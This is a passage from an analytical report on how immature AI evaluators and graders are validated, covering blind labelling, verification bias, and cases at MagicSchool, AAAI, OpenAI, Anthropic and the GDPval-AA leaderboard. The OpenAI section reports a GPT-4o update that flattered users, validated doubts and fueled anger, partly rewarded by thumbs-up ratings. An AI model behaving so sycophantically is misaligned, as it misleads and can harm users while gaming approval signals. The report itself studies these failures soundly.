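Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found no loss of quality when annotators started from a parser's output. Four annotators marked Czech sentences, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting the parser. Without other aids, they linked 96.5% of words correctly either way, and across the whole experiment working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. The answer key came from settling disagreements among all four annotators. Two of them had worked from scratch on each text,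 so most parser errors the other two accepted should have come to light.

The results are compatible, because deference spoils a share d(1 − a) of the labels, which is small if the tool is rarely wrong. The Czech parser had scored about 91% in earlier tests, while the English parsers scored 82% on the learners' sentences. Pre-filling labels may therefore be a sensible way to build a data set when the tool's accuracy is known. For an immature evaluator, a is unknown, and the labels are meant to measure it.

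### The same problem in medicine

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes one of these errors, incorporation bias, in which the test under study is part of the standard used to judge it. One study examined how well X-rays and CT scans detect blockages in a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. It counted a shunt as blocked if surgeons decided to operate, but the surgeons had looked at the same X-rays and scans before deciding. The images therefore influenced the standard they were judged against, which made them look more accurate than they were.

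The case of Schroeder's annotators resembles diagnostic review bias, in which the person who reads the reference test already knows the result of the test under study. Pavlou and colleagues note that a positive result may make that person search harder for signs of disease. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a grader has flagged a transcript may read it more suspiciously and find something to object to.

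### Checking only the flags

Verification bias arises when researchers apply the trusted test mainly to people whom the new test has flagged. AI teams do the same when they read flagged transcripts and ignore the rest, and it distorts the result even if every label is correct. In the first example in this report, an evaluator flagged 50 of 1,000 chatbot replies. If experts check only those, they get this table:

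| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags the reply | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Evaluator lets it pass | ? | ? | 950 |

Precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%, whatever the missing numbers are. Sensitivity could be anywhere from 4%, if all 950 unflagged replies were harmful, to 100%, if none were. The true figure in the example was 40%, but a team that checks only flagged replies won't learn that, even after a year. It will see a long list of confirmed problems and may reasonably think the evaluator works well.

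Police forces have relied on evidence of this kind. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examined research on how well officers can tell that someone has taken drugs. In two of the three studies, laboratories tested only people whom the officers had already judged to be on drugs, so nobody could count the drug users the officers had missed. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the same mistake, known as verification bias, in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

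Checking a few unflagged cases helps, but only if the analysis allows for how few they are. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine 500 people who have a scan for cancer:

- The scan looks abnormal for 100 people. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer.
- It looks normal for 400 people. Of these, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 turn out to have cancer.

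Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five missed cancers found among them represent about 50. Scaling up the results for people with abnormal scans in the same way gives about 67 cancers caught, and the corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. This assumes that the people who had biopsies were typical of everyone with the same scan result.

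The corrected figure is very sensitive to the biopsy results. It would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none.

### Blind labels on a random sample

The remedy is to draw a random sample of all the evaluator's cases, including those it passed, and have people label them before they see any of the evaluator's output. The researchers lock these labels, then compare them with the evaluator's. If someone rereads a disagreement and decides that the evaluator was right, the researchers should report both the original and revised labels.

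Several recent studies take most of these precautions. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) used an AI judge to assess about 144,000 claims that language models had made about users. A person labeled 400 of them without seeing the judge's label, its reasoning or which model had made the claim. The researchers shuffled the claims so that their order would not reveal any of this information.

Researchers can use blind labels to confirm that an evaluator is good, as well as to expose a poor one. *INFUSE* (2026) tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Three annotators labeled 219 cases blind, and the researchers ran a program to check that the files did not reveal the AI judges' answers. A committee of AI judges agreed closely with the human consensus (kappa 0.92), at least as closely as the annotators agreed with one another (0.85). A single cheap judge,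 GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.53 and missed many of the successful attacks.

Even a small blind check is informative. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, labeled 50 randomly chosen replies without seeing the AI grader's scores and agreed with the grader on 90% of them. The margin of error is about eight points either way. Okumura was the only labeler, and all 50 replies came from one model under one of the study's two conditions, so the check is weak evidence about the other replies.

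Blind labeling takes longer, which is why Langner and colleagues gave it up, but the extra time is modest for a small sample. At five minutes each, 400 transcripts take about 33 hours to label blind. If showing the evaluator's output sped up the work as much as the Czech parser did, the same labels would take 20 hours. Skipping blinding would save the team about 13 hours, but they could not interpret the result. On a project the size of the two-million-word Czech treebank, the parser and the other aids save about 2,000 hours for each annotator who goes through the text, so it makes more sense to use pre-filled labels for most of the text and blind ones for a sample.

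Rare faults are a bigger problem because a blind sample will contain few of them. Of the 950 replies that the evaluator passed in the table above, 60 were harmful, so a blind sample of 200 would contain about 13 harmful replies, enough to place the evaluator's sensitivity between roughly 30% and 60%. But in the example of 10,000 transcripts, only 10 of the 9,415 transcripts the evaluator passed were faulty. People would have to read about 4,700 of these to expect to find even five faulty ones. A team can plant faulty transcripts to get more cases, but then it measures sensitivity only to the kinds of fault it thought to plant.

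### Keeping the sample clean after release

Once provisional scores circulate, the people best qualified to label a sample may already know how the evaluator scored it. Engineers remember transcripts that the evaluator flagged, and they discuss them in bug reports. Hiding the score on the labeling form does not help if the labeler has already read about the case.

It is harder to keep labelers from knowing the overall results than to hide individual scores from them. A labeler who has read that 3% of conversations are unsafe may look for about that many. One who has spent months reading an evaluator's flags may come to think of "unsafe" as the kind of thing it flags, particularly since people's criteria shift as they grade. None of the experiments above tested whether such knowledge biases labels when individual scores are hidden. It probably does less harm than seeing the evaluator's verdict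 on the case being labeled.

The problem is manageable because most systems constantly produce new cases. A team can set aside a random 2% of them as they arrive, hide the evaluator's output on those cases from everyone, and send them to blind labelers before adding them to the dashboard. Labelers from outside the team would also be free of the team's assumptions. The team has to draw the random sample before sorting cases by score, because a queue that puts the most suspicious cases first reveals how the evaluator scored them.

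A team can therefore release provisional results and still validate the evaluator, but it has to set up the protected sample before the release. Labels that people made after seeing the output can't be repaired, because nobody recorded what they would have said without it. If the system produces few cases, or if everyone competent to judge them also uses the scores, a silent run is safer.

### When assisted labels are better

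One objection to blind labels is that people often label less accurately without help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowdworkers and an AI system with a search engine check 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini model for factual accuracy. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. The researchers gave people the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident and kept the AI's verdicts on the rest. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict.

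People relied too much on the AI when the display included its verdict, explanation and confidence. As they got better at the task, showing them the evidence alone stopped making a difference, and the displays that pushed them toward an answer made them less accurate.

Assistance was clearly worthwhile here for someone who wants correct labels. But Jain and colleagues could tell which labels were better only because they had reference labels from high-quality raters. Without those, they could not have distinguished labels that had improved from labels that had merely moved toward the AI's judgments.

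The study also shows that labels used for validation must be accurate as well as blind. Suppose this AI had been checked against blind labels from single crowdworkers. If the AI and the crowdworkers made their errors independently, they would have agreed on only about 69% of sentences, and a tool that is right 88% of the time would have looked poor. Blind labels from weak judges can understate an evaluator's accuracy as badly as labels from people who saw its results overstate it. The sample therefore needs to be labelled by experts, or at least by several people per case with enough time to look things up.

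On hard cases, experts may want to see the AI's evidence. They can label the case blind, then read the evidence and revise their label if it persuades them. The revised label is probably better for a data set, but the first is safer for measuring the evaluator, because an AI that has missed an important source will also leave it out of the evidence.

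## What happened where immature evaluators were used, or were missing

Experiments can measure how a wrong score affects the people who see it, but they do not show whether an organization gains or loses by using an immature evaluator. Four field cases from a school software company, a scientific conference and two AI developers give some idea. The stakes rise across the cases, from a list of replies for staff to read to the release of a new model. Most of the facts come from the organizations themselves, and none of the cases had a comparison group.

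### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners, writing feedback and chatbots for students. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how the company checks what these tools write. Each grader is an AI model that checks for one kind of fault, such as a false fact, excessive praise or a failure to respond to a student in distress, and returns "pass" or "fail" with a reason. The graders check the text after it is written, while separate software moderates conversations as they happen. Failures go to analysts and dashboards, and can lead the company to change a prompt or hold back an update.

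Over six months the graders made 2.5 million judgments, about 140,000 of them failures. The team then had a second language model re-examine every failure, and it did not confirm 94% of them. One side must be wrong in each disagreement, so the team knew, without collecting any human labels, that the graders and the second model had made about 130,000 wrong verdicts between them. Some of those errors could be the second model's, so the 94% were not necessarily all false alarms.

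On one day, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11%, though the tools had not changed. A vendor had upgraded the model behind the grader, and staff had to spend time working out that this was the cause. A rule tying releases to that score would have blocked almost everything that day.

The team changed 16 of the 21 graders to judge each reply up to three, four or five times and fail it only if every run returns "fail". The first "pass" ends the process, so a good reply usually needs only one run. Replies with split verdicts now go on a separate, lower-priority list.

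When the team required three runs with the same instructions to agree, instead of relying on one, failures fell by only about 40% on average across the three graders it tried. If errors were independent between runs, a grader that wrongly fails 10% of good replies would wrongly fail only 0.1% of them in all three runs. The model was apparently repeating most of its false alarms. Requiring unanimity can also let real faults through. A grader that catches a certain fault 90% of the time would catch it in all five runs only 59% of the time if its errors were independent.

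The team also chose a model for each grader, instead of using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all of them as before. Sonnet 4.5 was still the best at judging tone and teaching quality, but GPT-5.4 was better at checklist-like tasks such as verifying mathematics.

The third change, to the graders' written instructions, probably mattered most, judging by the team's records. Many graders must now pass a reply if the fault is debatable, ignore a fault that affects only a small part of the reply, or judge the reply as a whole instead of failing it for any one item on a list. For example, the grader for excessive praise used to fail any reply with three phrases of strong praise close together, so it flagged warm replies that also corrected the student's mistakes. It now fails a reply only if there are at least five such phrases and the praise is obvious on a first reading and crowds out the teaching. If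 the grader has to count phrase by phrase to reach five, it must pass the reply.

Rohlfs and colleagues tested the old and new graders on two sets of invented cases. One contained 2,482 difficult requests with replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other contained 570 severe failures.

| | Old graders | New graders |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 replies | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
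| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |
| Severe failures caught by the worst grader | 73% | 100% |

An analyst would have had to read about 167 of the old flags to find one real fault, compared with two of the new ones.

The team checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand, so the two precision figures are not strictly comparable. But the old precision would have been only 6% even if the rules had discarded nine real faults for every one they kept. A more serious problem is that the team adjusted the graders on the same 2,482 replies it used to test them. Precision is also likely to be lower on real traffic, where faults are rarer.

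The average combines graders with very different precision. Two graders that look for cut-off or malformed replies found 30 of the 43 real faults, and all their flags were right. The other 19 graders raised 58 flags, of which 13 were right, a precision of 22%. An analyst should therefore still expect most flags on matters such as tone, teaching quality and student safety to be false.

The perfect score on severe failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. The team invented every case and kept only those that both people and AI judges considered clear failures, so the set favors faults that AI judges recognize. Some graders were tested on very few cases, and one that catches 12 out of 12 could still be missing a quarter of such failures. Above all, the set contains no moderate faults, which graders told to pass anything debatable are most likely to let through. The team read the flagged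 replies from the larger set but did not label the rest, so the share of ordinary faults that the graders catch is unknown.

The severe cases were still useful for rejecting bad changes. One proposed version of the student-safety grader passed a reply that answered a student's academic question but ignored clear signs of distress in the same message, so the team discarded that version.

MagicSchool's team used its graders before they worked properly, and repaired them by reading the replies they flagged. Whoever wrote the rule about three phrases of praise had presumably not foreseen that it would penalize replies for being polite in the way good teachers are, but the flagged replies made this obvious. If the team had kept the graders switched off until they worked, it would not have had these flags to learn from.

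However, the repair only required the graders to run and somebody to read a sample of the results, not a queue of 140,000 failures. If the team had run the graders silently and read a few hundred flags, they would probably have found the same problems and spared the analysts. The drawback is that the analysts would not have received the real faults in the queue. There were about 8,400 of these if the 6% of failures that the second model confirmed were all real, although analysts had no easy way to find them before that model sorted the queue.

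MagicSchool has held back five other graders, which check whether a reply follows all the instructions that apply to it. Their best versions still flagged between 2% and 21% of the test replies. The team now thinks building a separate grader for each important instruction would be better.

### AI reviews without scores at a conference

MagicSchool's graders gave verdicts, but the organizers of AAAI, a large AI conference, tried an evaluator that gave only criticism. The conference received more than 30,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one AI review alongside at least two human ones.

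OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate steps. It could run code and search for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. All the reviews together took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

The organizers labeled each review as AI-generated and did not use it to replace a human reviewer. The reviews contained no score and no recommendation to accept or reject, so nobody could rank papers by the AI's opinion or set a cutoff. Anyone who wanted to use a review had to consider a particular criticism, which they could check against the paper. The organizers also checked 100 of the reviews for invented references. They found none among the 1,356 references, and the only mistake was a wrong venue for a real paper.

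An optional survey asked authors, reviewers and the senior committee members who handle decisions what they thought of the reviews. The last three rows include only reviewers and committee members.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reviews were useful | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| AI reviews would be useful in future | 61.5% | 14.5% |
| The AI found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
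| The AI overlooked points that a human would probably have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| The AI review changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

People rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine qualities, most clearly for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors of their own and made too much of minor problems. In written comments, some worried that AI reviews could mislead reviewers and the people making decisions.

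The respondents may not be typical. The conference had more than 28,000 reviewers and committee members and received 1,434 questionnaires about AI reviews from them, so at most about 5% responded.

The survey's closest measure of anchoring is the 13.8% who said the AI review changed their view, but people can report a change only if they know what they would otherwise have thought. Anyone who read the AI's review before forming an opinion had no earlier opinion to compare with. A review may also draw someone's attention to a weakness that they examine, find convincing and later remember as their own objection. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators felt more confident after seeing GPT-4's suggestions, even though the suggestions had strongly influenced their labels.

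A change of opinion can also be an improvement, as when a reviewer lowers their opinion of a paper because the AI found a real mistake in a proof. The survey cannot separate these cases from the harmful ones.

The 13.8% share is also sizable. If every human reviewer changed their mind at that rate, and each paper had two reviewers deciding independently, at least one would have changed their mind on about a quarter of the papers, or nearly 6,000.

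The organizers could have answered the question much better with a randomized trial, by withholding the AI review from half of the papers and comparing the human scores and the decisions. Since every paper received an AI review, nobody can tell which papers the conference accepted or rejected because of the AI. Biswas and colleagues cite a randomized study of AI feedback to reviewers at another conference, ICLR 2025, so such a trial was feasible.

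Biswas and colleagues measured how many errors the system finds by planting 783 flaws in copies of papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to review the paper. It found 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. Reviewers and authors did not have these figures when the conference reviews went out, because Biswas and colleagues planted the flaws with GPT-5.4, which was not yet available.

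A detection rate does not show how often the AI criticizes something that is correct. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) lists the AAAI pilot among the projects that did not test for false positives on clean papers. The paper reports such a test of 12 other AI reviewers, using 30 recent papers and 357 planted errors. Most had false-positive rates below 10%, but their detection rates varied widely. With the same one-sentence prompt, three leading models found 12%, 37% and 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Differences this large make these results a poor guide to the accuracy of the AAAI reviewer.

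### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI had no evaluator for sycophancy when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI had recognized the problem by April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

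OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how the update passed its checks. Results on the standard tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy.

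OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process, and no test in that process tracked sycophancy. The company trusted the favorable numbers over the testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

One can read the case as showing the harm in excluding immature signals. Even a rough test for sycophancy, with unknown error rates, might have helped the testers identify what made them uneasy and prompted someone to look at more conversations. A false alarm would only have delayed an update that OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle.

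The case also shows the danger of trusting established metrics that nobody has validated for the fault in question. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like to hear that they are right, so sycophancy could raise a model's score. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for this update, and its A/B tests included the same kind of rating. The test thus partly measured whether the model had learned to earn the approval that its training rewarded. A good result was almost no evidence against sycophancy, however many users took part.

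The second reading better explains why the decision went wrong, since OpenAI gave the A/B result more weight than it deserved. But a company can't ask whether a metric would reveal a particular fault until someone has thought of that fault. Only the testers had hinted at this one, so in practice OpenAI also needed their imprecise signal.

It is easy to overrate that hint in hindsight. This was one of several major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the others caused no comparable trouble. If the testers had felt uneasy about most of those too, their unease would have been a poor reason to stop this one. It is also uncertain whether the sycophancy research of the time could have produced a test that caught the problem. The warning OpenAI overruled came from people, so the case is better evidence of how a company treats qualitative findings than of how well an immature AI evaluator would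 have performed.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. The company also committed to blocking launches "based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good.

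Under OpenAI's promise, a worrying result from an immature test can stop a launch that the established metrics favor, but a reassuring result from such a test cannot outweigh a bad one elsewhere. OpenAI did not specify how strong a worrying signal has to be to stop a launch. If the threshold is too low, staff will have to overrule some test before every launch, and may soon do so out of habit.

### Provisional safeguards for Claude Opus 4

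Later in May 2025, Anthropic took precautions because tests were inconclusive. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also requires these safeguards if Anthropic has not determined that the model is far enough below that threshold.

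Many of the important tests relied on human participants and experts instead of AI evaluators. These tests were immature in a similar sense, because nobody knew how well their results predicted real-world danger. In the main trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans.

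| Help available | Average score | Ratio to internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. But the groups were so small that the ratio was very uncertain. If the two scores were at opposite ends of their stated margins, it could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

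Other tests gave conflicting results. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored above the level that Anthropic had set as a sign of dangerous ability. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the level of concern of 27. Anthropic could neither establish that the model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards nor rule it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) calls the company's use of those safeguards "a precautionary, provisional action".

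The safeguards included classifiers that check requests and replies in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also strengthened its defenses against theft of the model and paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic did this early to have the protections ready before they became necessary and to begin improving them through use. The company expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests. In its announcement, it said it might "remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

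Inconclusive tests were a reasonable basis for this decision, because a mistake would have cost Anthropic some money and inconvenienced some biologists. The same tests needed to be much more reliable for the decision to release Sonnet 4 with ordinary protections, because a mistake could have left a dangerous model poorly guarded. Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 came from an earlier version that was probably less capable, and its scores on both virology tasks fell in a middle range that required further evaluation under Anthropic's own criteria. Experts who tested both models found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4, which supports the decision. But clearing Sonnet 4 was still the riskier use of immature tests, even though the safeguards for Opus 4 were explained at greater length.

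### From a provisional step to a standing rule

Nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) still described significant uncertainty about the risk from Opus 4 and the more advanced models that followed. Experts disagreed about how much practical laboratory skill matters, and the tests used safer substitutes for the real tasks.

By then Anthropic required the safeguards for every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. It compared models using automated tests. The requirement covered Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 kept the ordinary protections. Anthropic no longer ran the expensive human trial on its leading models, and its evidence for Opus 4.6 included the trial result for Opus 4. It reserved new trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter safeguards.

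This is a sensible way to use expensive evidence, because a company needs better evidence to relax a precaution than to keep one. But it also meant that routine tests of the leading models were unlikely to show that their safeguards were unnecessary. The protections were still called provisional, but Anthropic had stopped collecting the evidence most likely to justify removing them. Later in 2026, the company was treating several newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give novices significant help, so their safeguards were no longer merely a precaution.

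Anthropic said in September 2026 that Opus 4 had been well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, the radio station WDBO reported. The original question was about novices, so this statement does not settle it.

The safeguards also had drawbacks. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. This suggests that the classifiers got in the way of a considerable amount of legitimate work. Anthropic had also reduced its emphasis on monitoring conversations after the fact, which it had planned as a backstop, because the results were not useful enough to act on.

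It is hard to tell whether the safeguards prevented any harm, because biological attacks are so rare that a year without one would be likely anyway. Anthropic knew of no publicly available method that reliably defeated its classifiers across the whole range of dangerous questions, although testers it had invited or paid found some privately.

The classifiers also had a gap that the February report missed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges during the gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of anything suspicious. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models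 had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 transcripts and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

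No team could have read 133 million exchanges, so an AI evaluator was the only practical way to search them all. How reassuring the result is depends on Sonnet 5's sensitivity. Anthropic could estimate this by counting how many of its testers' deliberate attempts to get dangerous help Sonnet 5 had flagged.

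## How provisional scores become trusted ones

Anthropic published the decisions that turned its provisional safeguards into a standing rule. In silent promotion, no one makes such a decision. People who know a score's weaknesses pass it on to people who don't, and some of its caveats get left out along the way.

### How a score loses its caveats

James March and Herbert Simon described the basic process in *Organizations* (1958) and called it "uncertainty absorption". Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipients cannot judge whether the conclusion is right, so they have to trust the sender. Organizations could hardly work otherwise, since no manager can read everything, but the recipients don't learn about any doubts the evidence raised.

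A provisional score from an AI evaluator can lose its caveats over several steps without anyone being dishonest or especially careless. For example, an engineer reads 50 flagged transcripts and finds a third of the flags doubtful. Her report puts the rate of unsafe replies at 3% and mentions the doubtful flags. A colleague copies the rate into a table that has room for only one number per model. The company allows at most 2.5%, so the next person hears only that the model failed. That person can't tell whether the model missed the limit by half a point or by twenty, or see that the doubtful flags could account for the whole excess.

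Software can also pass on a provisional score without its caveats. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google warned of "undeclared consumers". If a model writes its predictions to a shared file or log, other teams can build systems that read them without telling the model's owners. When the owners change the model, perhaps for the better, those systems can break. An immature evaluator is especially likely to cause this problem, because its owners expect to keep changing it. They also can't send a warning or a withdrawal notice to users they don't know about. Sculley and colleagues suggested restricting access to the predictions.

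A public leaderboard has no such restrictions, and anyone can copy a number from it.

### GDPval's experts and its experimental grader

OpenAI built *GDPval* to compare AI models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, such as making a one-page stage plan for a touring band (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and a professional, then chose the better one or called a tie. Three experts judged each of three attempts at 220 tasks, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so evaluating one model took roughly a year of full-time work, or less where an expert ranked several models' work together.

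OpenAI therefore also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, and let the public use it as an experimental service. Patwardhan and colleagues reported that it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. "Agreement" has a particular meaning here. A verdict counts as 1 if it favors the model, 0 if it favors the human and 0.5 for a tie, and

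agreement = average of 1 − |H − A|

where H is the expert's verdict and A is the grader's. A grader that flipped a coin between the model and the human would score 50%, and so would one that always called a tie, if the experts never did. On a scale that effectively starts at 50%, the grader covered about three quarters of the distance from guessing to a second expert.

That average is respectable, but agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work experts could easily tell from a professional's. If experts prefer the human's work 90% of the time, a grader that always picks the human scores at least 90% without reading anything. The grader agreed less with the experts on the output of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favor their own answers. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access.

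Patwardhan and colleagues stated these limits, used human experts to grade their main results, and wrote that they did not consider the automated grader a full substitute for experts. At least one news article, Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, reported that experts had graded the results and quoted the caveat about the automated grader.

### The same tasks with a different judge

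In January 2026 Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company whose rankings developers and business customers follow closely, added a test called GDPval-AA to its headline Intelligence Index. GDPval-AA used OpenAI's 220 public tasks but not OpenAI's grader. Instead, a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared the work of two AI models and picked the better one or declared a tie. The 65.7% figure describes a different grader making a different kind of comparison, so it is not evidence for or against GDPval-AA.

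The company turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected result. On the standard scale, a lead of R points means an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400)), with a tie counting as half a win. VentureBeat reported ratings of 1442 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 1403 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That 39-point gap means the judge would favor GPT-5.2 about 56% of the time.

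VentureBeat wrote that the scores came from "blind pairwise comparisons" and did not mention that a language model made them. Two paragraphs later it gave OpenAI's own figure from the original GDPval, where GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals on 70.9% of tasks. A reader could easily conclude that experts had produced both numbers.

The wording came from Artificial Analysis, whose *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* in March 2026 also described the ratings as derived from "blind pairwise comparisons" and referred readers to a separate methodology page for the details. The GDPval paper uses the same phrase for comparisons by industry experts. The leaderboard's summary said that the top model scored highest "on GDPval", without the "-AA". The phrase is accurate for both tests, since the AI judge did not know whose work it was reading either, but it leaves out the main difference between them, which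 is that GDPval-AA replaces the expert judges with an AI model.

VentureBeat also reported the company's estimate that the index as a whole had a 95% margin of error below 1%, based on running some models more than ten times. Repeated runs measure how consistent a score is but do not test whether the judge is biased.

### What is known about the judges' accuracy

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the judges' names and settings and explains how they receive documents and how the company hides which model produced each submission. But neither its account of GDPval-AA nor the company's announcements of June and September 2026 give a figure for how often the judges agree with human experts.

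The leaderboard offers a little indirect evidence on whether Gemini 3 Pro, the first judge, favored its own work. In Artificial Analysis' March ranking, it stood 32nd, with a rating of 1201 against 1667 for the leader. Any favoritism was therefore too weak to put it near the top, but we would need a ranking by experts to find out whether there was some.

A validation study needs experts to grade only a sample. Having them grade all 293 entries on the March leaderboard was impractical, because at OpenAI's rate it would have taken nearly 300 years of full-time work. But experts could make 400 blind comparisons in about ten person-weeks, enough to measure the judge's agreement with them to within about five percentage points. To be useful, the sample would have to consist mostly of close contests between strong models, because those decide the top of the ranking.

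The best-known critic was Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI at work. According to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026), an AI-written news item, he praised the company's transparency in general but said in April that this benchmark "needs to stop being reported". He objected that having a Gemini model judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing".

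The claim that the scores show nothing about quality is probably an overstatement. Strong models from several developers scored well above older and smaller ones, and a judge whose scores were unrelated to quality would not have produced that gap. The criticism is stronger for closely ranked models at the top, where a modest bias could change the order.

### A panel, a human reference point and an exit

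In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a second version of GDPval-AA. It replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of leading models, raised the limit on steps per task from 100 to 250, and set human performance at 1000 on its scale. The test made up 20% of the index, more than any other test.

| When | Who judged | Reference point | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 2025 | Human experts | A professional's work in each comparison | Main result of OpenAI's paper |
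| GDPval-AA, early 2026 | One language model | GPT-5.1 at 1000 | Part of the index |
| GDPval-AA v2, June 2026 | Rotating panel of models | Human performance at 1000 | 20% of the index |
| GDPval-AA v2.1, November 2026 | Panel of three models | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 | Published outside the index |

A panel makes the result depend less on one model's quirks. The human reference point created a new problem, because it encouraged people to read the scores as a comparison with professionals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was rated 1818, which is 818 points above human performance. If the standard Elo formula holds over so large a gap, that lead means an expected score of more than 99% against a professional. The model may really have been that good, but the judges may also have liked AI-written work more than experts do, and ratings built from many comparisons between models can exaggerate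 the gap to the human level. The announcement did not explain how the company had determined the human rating. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Mollick objected to this omission and to the continued use of AI judges.

The change also made older scores misleading for anyone who had copied them into a slide, because they were no longer comparable with those on the current leaderboard. LLM Reference's *GDPval-AA* results page lists a score of 1890 for Claude Opus 4.8, taken from Anthropic's launch material in May. In June, the new version gave the model 1638. Fable 5 fell from 1932 to 1818, so its lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 42 points to 180. Under the Elo formula, that raised its expected win rate against Opus 4.8 from about 56% to about 74%. The extra steps may have helped one model more than the other, so the judges may not account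 for all of the difference.

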